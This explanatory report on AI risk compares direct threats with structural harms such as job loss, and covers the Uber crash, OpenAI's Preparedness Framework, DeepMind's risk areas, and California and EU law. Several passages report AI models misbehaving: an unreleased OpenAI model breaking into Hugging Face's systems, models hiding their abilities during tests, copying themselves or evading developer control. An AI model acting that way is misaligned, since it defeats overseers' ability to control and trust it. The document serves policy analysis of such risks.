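| Technical accident: the software misread the road | Keep an object's history when its classification changes, and allow for jaywalkers | Uber's engineers |
| Human error: the operator stopped watching | Add a second operator, and a camera that detects inattention | Uber's operations managers |
| A known danger that people accepted (Krueger) | Hold managers liable, and let any employee ask for tests to stop | Courts and Uber's executives |
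| A feedback loop: smooth journeys made the company less careful (Kilian) | Make the safety team independent of the testing team | Uber's executives |
| Competitive pressure (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | Set safety rules that apply to every developer | Regulators |

These remedies are compatible, and Uber adopted most of those within its control after the crash. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

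But Uber couldn't change other developers' incentives. A company that pays for a second operator can test fewer cars on the same budget than a rival that doesn't. The NTSB therefore recommended that federal regulators require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that they evaluate each one. Submission was voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted an assessment, although California alone had issued testing permits to 62. The NTSB also asked Arizona to approve safety plans before allowing tests. When the investigation ended, 20 months after Herzberg's death, other companies could still test their cars in Arizona the way Uber had.

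## Are direct threats really near and structural harms distant?

Some of AI's structural harms, such as job loss, may have already begun, while some direct threats, such as an AI-aided pandemic, have never happened. Car crashes and cyberattacks do fit the assumption that attacks and accidents are "near-term" risks and structural harms are "long-term" ones. But the labels are confusing, partly because "long-term" can describe a harm that starts late, one that unfolds slowly or one that is merely uncertain. There is still good reason to expect many direct threats first, because a hacker can use a new model on the day of its release, while a company may need years to reorganise its work around it.

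### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers on the ethics and social effects of AI used the two labels. They found that people were running together four questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue come from today's AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** would it affect society immediately or far in the future?
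- **Certainty:** is it fairly well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** is the concern with harms of every size or mainly with very large ones?

The answer to each question is a matter of degree, and a single definition can switch from one question to another. For example, Miles Brundage's careers guide defined near-term issues as those society was already grappling with. It defined long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced, so cyberattacks would count as both.

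Typical examples of near-term issues included self-driving car accidents, biased algorithms and threats to privacy. So even among specialists, "near-term" didn't mean "direct".

People who mix up the questions can end up arguing about different things. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts thought superhuman AI was far off, and used it to dispute Nick Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger in advance.

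The table applies the four questions to two risks that the usual labels misplace. The answers are judgements.

| Question | Loss of junior office jobs | AI-aided pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's models can do some of the work | Unclear how much today's models would help a novice |
| Impacts | May have begun, and could last for decades | None yet, but fast once someone released the pathogen |
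| Certainty | Measurable, though the cause is disputed | Very uncertain |
| Extremity | From a harder start in working life to mass unemployment | Up to millions of deaths |

Job loss looks nearer than the pandemic on the first three questions, but that doesn't make the pandemic distant. Its date is uncertain, and it could come soon. Suppose the chance that someone starts such a pandemic is 2% every year. The average wait for the first one would be 50 years, but there would be an 18% chance of at least one within ten years. The first would also be more likely to come this year than in any particular later year.

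Prunkl and Whittlestone also worry that dividing AI issues into "near-term" and "long-term" leads researchers to neglect those in between. They suggest studying how current trends might change different sectors in five to ten years. They point out that systems already in use can cause long-term harm too, for example through unfair decisions that make inequality hard to reverse.

### One catastrophe or many small ones

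Existential risk is the usual example of a distant danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides it by how the catastrophe would happen. The **decisive** hypothesis is that AI far more intelligent than humans could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, an AI system with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

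The **accumulative** hypothesis is that many less severe disruptions could wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Many AI systems each affect part of society, and their effects reinforce one another, so none of them needs to be superhuman.

Her illustration is a story set in 2035, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. It goes roughly as follows:

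1. People can hardly tell AI-generated fakes from real events. Propagandists use personalised messages to sway elections and stir up unrest.
2. Criminals break into household devices such as internet-connected refrigerators, and combine hijacked devices into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Governments of many kinds adopt mass surveillance. People censor themselves and lose trust in the media and in institutions.
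4. Financial firms use AI to create complex, deceptive investments, and automated trading makes markets less stable.
5. Constant data collection and discriminatory profiling erode people's rights.
6. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause market crashes and riots, while earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order. AI failures spread through healthcare and communications.
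7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

The trigger at step 6 is a direct threat, but the damage depends on the structural harms that came before it. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10 and suffers one of size 8 every few years. If slow harms reduce this capacity by 0.25 a year, a shock of 8 will be too much for it after eight years, even though the shocks are no worse. An investigator would find an attack just before the collapse, but would have to look back over the eight years to learn why similar attacks once did so little damage.

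The best objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its chance of recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Connections can also help with recovery, as when vaccines from a few countries reached much of the world. In the numerical example, a society that repaired 0.25 of its resilience each year would never reach the breaking point.

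The wars at step 7 might make the damage permanent. But if a nuclear war destroyed civilisation, the ending would look much like a decisive catastrophe, with the earlier harms as its causes. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less likely than the decisive one, and calls for computer simulations to test it. Until someone runs them, the story shows that slow harms could matter to human survival, but gives little indication of how probable that is.

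### Catastrophic risk from existing AI

Two years earlier, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had asked a more modest question: whether existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely. An existential risk factor, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation itself but could push governments to use or develop weapons that would.

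They trace several paths from AI to such dangers:

- **Between states:** the belief that a rival is winning an AI race can discourage cooperation and safety precautions. It can also draw money into autonomous weapons and away from other existential dangers, and make war more likely.
- **Between states and companies:** technology companies can become hard to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
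- **Between states and citizens:** facial recognition and similar tools give governments more knowledge of people and more power over them. This could matter even if nobody died, because Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia.
- **Through information security:** AI can strengthen cyberattacks and disinformation. A government that can't trust its computers, or whose citizens don't trust its announcements, would find it harder to handle any emergency.

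A small increase in yearly risk can add up if it lasts. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.5% and an AI race raises it to 0.6%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war rises from 22% to 26%. The race would begin now, but the harm might come decades later, and nobody could tell afterwards whether that war would have happened anyway.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer these paths as a hypothesis and deliberately say little about AI's benefits. AI might also help governments detect an outbreak or verify a treaty, so their argument doesn't establish whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

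They also defend the time labels if people define them precisely. They define "near-term AI" as systems that already exist or that developers are actively building with a clear path to release. Because this definition covers only the technology, they can consistently say that near-term AI may contribute to a distant catastrophe.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The labels became part of a public quarrel in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence call to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected some of the angry replies. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wanted attention to go to existing problems, such as bias, environmental damage and threats to privacy. The computer scientist Mark Riedl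 pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the statement an attempt to interfere with regulation.

The journal *Nature* soon joined in with an editorial calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. A committee of the UK House of Lords agreed that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee's near-term security risks included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The harms that critics want policymakers to focus on are therefore both direct and structural.

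Sætra and Danaher respond that organisations routinely manage different risks at the same time. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while planning for the day its whole business model stops working. This shows that the two concerns are compatible, but it doesn't answer Riedl, because a company that manages two risks still has to split one budget between them. Sætra and Danaher accept that the objection has force if attention is scarce.

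*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the evidence and found that the claim that discussing extinction distracts people from immediate harms was largely unsupported. Attention to those harms hadn't fallen and had sometimes grown. However, it might have grown even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and researchers need a comparison group to find out.

### What headlines do to people's worries

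*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

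Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the group that read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
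|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, came very close to significance, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. People in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

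These results are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about the critics' main worry. Participants could rate one problem higher without rating another lower, whereas a minister who spends a million pounds on one problem can't spend it on another. The participants also weren't ministers or research funders, and they read five headlines once, not several years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

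### Two research fields that rarely meet

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, up to July 2025. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and tangible harms, including discrimination and working conditions, while the safety papers focused more on what AI systems might become able to do and how they might fail.

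An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how closely it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 or 4 as high. They left out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

| | Combines the fields' ideas | Doesn't combine them |
|---|---|---|
| **Engages closely with the other field** | Critical bridging: 59 papers | Radical confrontation: 32 papers |
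| **Doesn't engage closely** | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers | Disengagement: 3,373 papers |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total. Confrontational papers were rare, though over four times as common in ethics as in safety (1.48% against 0.34%). About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

Many of the papers counted as disengaged had no particular reason to mention the other field. A mathematician who studies how to make an image classifier more reliable, for example, can leave out labour law without refusing to engage with it. The scores also involve a fair amount of judgement. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

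The small number of confrontational papers suggests that the two fields quarrel more in public than in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study whether the fields compete for money. The division between the fields also doesn't match the division between direct threats and structural harms. Both fields study malicious use, for example, and papers from both discuss how races between developers undermine safety.

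### Why the labels are still useful

A driverless car crash has a date, a place and often a recording, so a regulator can count crashes and see whether a new rule reduces them. Structural harms are much harder to attribute. Economists disagree, for example, about how much AI has affected young workers' jobs. An official who concentrates on "near-term" risks may really be choosing the risks for which they can check whether a policy works, which is a sensible criterion.

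Slow harms also leave more time to adapt than a cyberattack does. Workers who see their occupation shrinking over 15 years can learn another, and schools can change what they teach.

That time is useful only if people notice the harm and begin early enough. The latest date to start is the date of the harm minus the time the remedy takes, so a distant harm can be more urgent than a near one if its remedy takes long enough. If a waterworks expects an attack in a year and can fix the weakness in a month, it has 11 months to spare. An industry that expects to run short of experienced engineers in ten years has to start training them now if the training takes ten years.

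Workers and voters could also lose influence while they wait, if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment.

### Does AI take decades to change an economy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same group. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because a new capability has to pass through four stages, each with its own delays:

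1. **Methods:** researchers develop a capability, such as a model that can write code.
2. **Products:** a company turns it into something reliable enough to use.
3. **Early adoption:** individuals learn what it is good for.
4. **Adaptation:** organisations, laws and social norms change to make full use of it.

They compare the last stage to the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around many small motors, which took decades.

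In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that people get about 25% more done when they use AI. The overall gain is still small because they use it for so few of their working hours.

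Attackers can skip most of these delays. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument about jobs doesn't carry over to misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. This is a much better reason to expect direct threats first than the general idea that direct harms come soon. It applies best to cyberattacks, since a biological attack also requires laboratory work.

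Slow adoption may even make direct threats worse. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. Many of them would have to buy tools, train staff and get approval before they could defend themselves with AI, while an attacker avoids these delays.

Events in 2026 fit this picture reasonably well. AI models took over the UK AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network for the first time, then took over its hardest one later that year. The employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI widened much more gradually.

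But the prediction of "decades" is about how long the whole change will take, and some people can be harmed in its first year. The same Knight Institute essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that US economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. All of that can be true while 22-year-olds find it harder to get their first office job.

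It is also hard to say what would disprove the theory. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a technical breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, because the causes of delay lie outside the technology. If so, the impressive test results of 2026 don't refute it. Figures on AI use would be a fairer test, but theirs predate the latest models. An AI agent that can operate a company's existing software might require less reorganisation than electric motors did, although the company would still need legal approval and customers' trust. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that the whole theory might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

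*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first and still end up unlike those of any earlier technology. Slow early adoption therefore can't show how large the eventual change will be or whether adoption will stay slow.

People have already misjudged which AI harms would come first. According to the AI as Normal Technology guide, many people thought AI-driven election manipulation was imminent, but it hadn't happened by September 2025. The harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users or act as companions surprised most observers.

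## Which of the two groups do laws and company safety rules cover?

Rules for the most advanced AI models mostly cover direct threats. OpenAI checks whether its models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the newest laws in California and the European Union focus on similar dangers. Structural harms fall mainly under broader laws on employment, competition, data protection and human rights. Those laws protect people in particular situations, such as an employee facing redundancy, but none of them requires a developer to estimate, before releasing a new model, how many jobs it might eliminate.

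### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides which capabilities to watch. It concerns "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
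- **Measurable:** tests of a model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario would cause severe harm.
- **Net new:** the same people could not cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

Three kinds of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The table applies the criteria to an attack on a power grid and to mass unemployment. The answers are judgements and do not come from OpenAI.

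| Criterion | Attack on a power grid | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Largely, in simulated networks | Doubtful |
| Severe | Only if the blackout is wide and long | Yes, if millions of people lose work |
| Net new | Only if AI helps attackers who couldn't have done it before | Arguably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not |

Whether the grid attack meets OpenAI's threshold depends on its scale. The accidental 2003 blackout in the US and Canada cut power to about 50 million people and cost the US an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, far below the threshold. A 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined a cyberattack that blacked out 15 US states and put the cost at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, which would clearly be severe.

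Attacks on grids aren't new either. In 2015, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours without a modern AI model. But under the criterion, whether a risk is net new also depends on who could carry out the attack and at what cost. If AI let a small criminal gang do what once took a well-funded team, the risk would be net new.

Mass unemployment could easily be severe. If two million people lost jobs paying $60,000 a year and were out of work for two years, they would lose $240 billion in wages. Some of that money might reach customers as lower prices or shareholders as profit, so economists could disagree about how much of the loss to count as damage.

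The unemployment case is weakest on measurement and speed. A test can show which tasks a model can do, but not how many employers will use it or what they will do with their staff. The harm would build up over years, and governments could respond with benefits or retraining. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose political influence as employers and governments stop needing them, the harm might become irreversible, and could then meet the last criterion despite being slow.

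The last criterion comes close to sorting risks by immediacy. But it concerns how fast a harm happens, rather than how soon it begins, and the words "or irremediable" allow it to include slow harms. AI self-improvement qualified partly because of those words. A model that speeds up research doesn't hurt anyone right away, but OpenAI considers a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration potentially irremediable because the company's oversight might not keep up.

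### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The choice of categories matters because OpenAI has to act when a model reaches a threshold in one of them. At the "High" threshold, the company must have safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might rate as Critical for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement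 learning run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

These steps were costly for a company racing its competitors. A finding about jobs could not have triggered them under the framework, which has no threshold for jobs.

A company can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November assessment, which rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz welcomed the candour about self-improvement but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

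### Has OpenAI rewritten the criteria?

OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the events of August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. In its post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, but didn't mention the five criteria.

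In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the rewritten framework as still in preparation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the same three categories. The April 2025 version therefore appears to be the latest full text, and its criteria probably still apply.

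The changes OpenAI has described would strengthen its defences against direct threats, for example by isolating models better during training and adding more checks for deception. They wouldn't extend its safety rules to structural harms. Company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman do discuss such harms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they co-wrote in November 2026. They call for preserving individual agency and say competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has no tracked category for loss of individual agency or concentration of power.

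### Why Google DeepMind sets structural risks aside

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence names four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a person uses AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly does something its developer wouldn't want.
- **Mistakes:** an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
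- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so that changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented it.

The paper's definition of structural risk closely follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Its team, led by Rohin Shah, expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and introducing it gradually, to deal with most mistakes, and thinks severe harm is less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

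They leave out structural risks for different reasons. The category is much larger, and each risk in it may need its own solution. Many of those solutions would require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to provide.

This argument is about who can act, not which risks matter most, and it is convincing for many structural harms. Google DeepMind can train a model to refuse to help with a nerve agent, but it can't redesign a country's unemployment insurance. The argument is weaker for races between AI developers, because Google DeepMind is competing in them. A company can't end such a race alone, but it can decide how long to test a model before release and whether to support rules that would also bind its rivals.

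### A single incident in California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law sets the threshold at a single incident, to which an advanced model materially contributes, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the threshold as 50 fatalities or $1 billion, omitting serious injuries.

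California's financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, if "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion or more. But the law is narrower in another way, because the model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
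- evade the control of its developer or user.

Job losses meet none of the definition's conditions. They don't come from a single incident, lost wages aren't property damage, and a model that drafts reports for an employer isn't doing anything on the list. If ten million workers each lost $1,000 over five years because of AI, the total loss of $10 billion still wouldn't meet the definition.

The definition also leaves out some direct threats. It would not cover sixty fatal driverless car crashes in a year, because each crash would be a separate incident. It might not cover a cyberattack in which hackers closely directed a model at every step, because the model would have had human oversight. The theft from Binance was large enough to count, but investigators would have to show that an advanced model had carried it out without meaningful supervision or had done something else on the list.

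A practical reason for this narrow definition is that officials can date an incident, ask the developer for records and check whether it reported the event on time. Nobody could do that for a gradual fall in trainee hiring across thousands of firms. But because the definition determines what developers must plan for under the law, they have no duty to plan for job losses.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

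The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable of these models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

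That definition could include some structural harms. But the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic" for effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

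| | EU code of practice | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a risk systemic | Its scale, and its link to the most capable models | Harm through widespread use of AI in society |
| Risks named as systemic | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Labour markets, human autonomy |
| A model helps hackers black out a country | Systemic | Malicious use |
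| An AI system escapes its developer's control | Systemic | Malfunction |
| Employers hire fewer trainees | Not among the four | Systemic |

The two lists have no entry in common. An official who read that a company had "assessed systemic risks" could easily think it had studied unemployment, when it had tested whether its model could write malicious code. OpenAI uses "systemic" even more broadly, for both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's.

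Under the code, developers should also look for other systemic risks, such as concentration of power. They can therefore consider structural harms, but they have much more discretion over these than over the four named risks.

Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to a structural harm, because many separate campaigns could gradually erode trust. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the company's 2025 update, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, left it to other company policies. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

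A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again in the separate framework it published to meet its legal obligations. That framework defines three tiers of capability for cyber offence, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release suits many of these risks better than testing it beforehand. The EU's code could return manipulation to OpenAI's list of risks, but there was still no agreed way to test for it.

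Testing may still be possible, however. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, after studying how models change people's beliefs and behaviour.

### What protects a trainee?

The laws that deal with structural harms mostly predate today's AI models. To see how far they reach, suppose a European insurer stops hiring trainees because a model can do their work. It also uses AI to rank applicants for other jobs, score employees' performance and reject small claims. It rents the model from one of three big suppliers.

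Labour law would do little about the missing trainee jobs, because its redundancy rules apply to dismissals and the insurer hasn't dismissed anyone. EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies, and US law generally requires bigger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Such rules also would not have covered most of the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers, since it came mainly from reduced hiring.

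Competition law could help if the supplier used its power unfairly, for example by forcing the insurer to buy its other software. Regulators can also block a merger between suppliers. But in the EU and the US, a company can lawfully become dominant by offering a better or cheaper product. If only three suppliers remain because developing a leading model costs so much, they may not have broken any competition law.

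Data protection law gives the insurer's customers stronger rights. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, if software alone rejects a claim and the consequences are serious enough, the customer can usually contest the decision and have a person review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

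Enforcement often comes late. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data in the childcare benefits affair, months after the government had resigned.

Courts can use human rights law to stop a whole system. In 2020, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to predict welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Claimants can use this kind of law most directly against governments. It would be harder to use against an insurer, and harder still against a change in the job market that no single organisation decided on.

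All these laws protect people who already have a connection with an organisation, such as its employees, customers or citizens, so a graduate has nobody to sue if the jobs they would have applied for are never advertised. Unemployment benefits and public training can help without proof that AI caused the problem, although many countries restrict unemployment insurance to people who have worked before.

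### The EU's delayed rules for high-risk uses

The part of the AI Act that would affect the insurer most is its rules on "high-risk" uses. These uses include software that ranks job applicants or monitors workers, systems that decide who gets public benefits or how much someone can borrow, and AI safety components in water and electricity supply. The rules therefore cover both direct threats to infrastructure and some of the harms to dignity that come from automated decisions.

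Companies would have to manage the risks of these systems, use suitable data, keep records and arrange human oversight. The insurer would also have to tell its workers before using such a system on them. But the rules cover how the insurer treats each applicant, not how many people it hires, so it could meet every requirement for a fair recruitment system and still offer no trainee jobs.

These duties were set to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The duties now begin in December 2027 for most of the listed uses, including hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

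By contrast, the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers therefore had to assess the risk of cyberattacks well before employers had to meet the Act's standards for automated hiring. But since February 2025 the Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions, as well as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in seriously harmful ways.

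### Is it impossible to test for structural harms?

One explanation for the gap is that companies can test a model for dangerous skills but not for social change. Suppose a model can do 40% of a trainee accountant's tasks. If firms that employ 5% of trainees give it all those tasks, demand for trainee work falls by 2%. If the firms employ 80% of trainees, demand falls by 32%. The model's test score is the same in both cases. Lower prices might also bring the firms enough new clients to offset some of the fall.

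The other explanation is that rules cover what is easy to measure. OpenAI explicitly requires a tracked category to be measurable, which excludes serious dangers that have no good test. Its five "research categories" are for dangers it can't yet assess rigorously. None of them covers jobs or concentrated power, although such structural harms might have fit there. All five concern what a model could do, such as hiding its abilities during a test, copying itself or helping someone make a nuclear weapon.

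Cybersecurity tests have a similar limitation to tests of job skills. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network, the result didn't show how many real companies hackers would attack, but OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute still treat such results as a warning. Developers could publish similar warnings about work. OpenAI already has a suitable test in GDPval, which it introduced in 2025 to compare models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations.

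It is harder to decide what a company should do after a warning about jobs. If a model is dangerously good at hacking, its developer can try to block requests from attackers and keep serving everyone else. But an employer who replaces a trainee and one who helps a trainee learn may make the same request, such as "draft this report", so no filter can reliably tell them apart. If the developer withheld the model altogether, employers might buy a competitor's. Many people would also object to a private company deciding how many jobs an economy should keep.

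That explains why possible job losses don't lead developers to hold back models, but not why governments collect so little information about those losses. In November 2025 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Layoff reports would not cover jobs that employers never advertised, so a better bill would also require companies to report on hiring. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel expected cost-effective measures to reduce the risk from concentrated power about as much as the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, which is some reason to think action could help.
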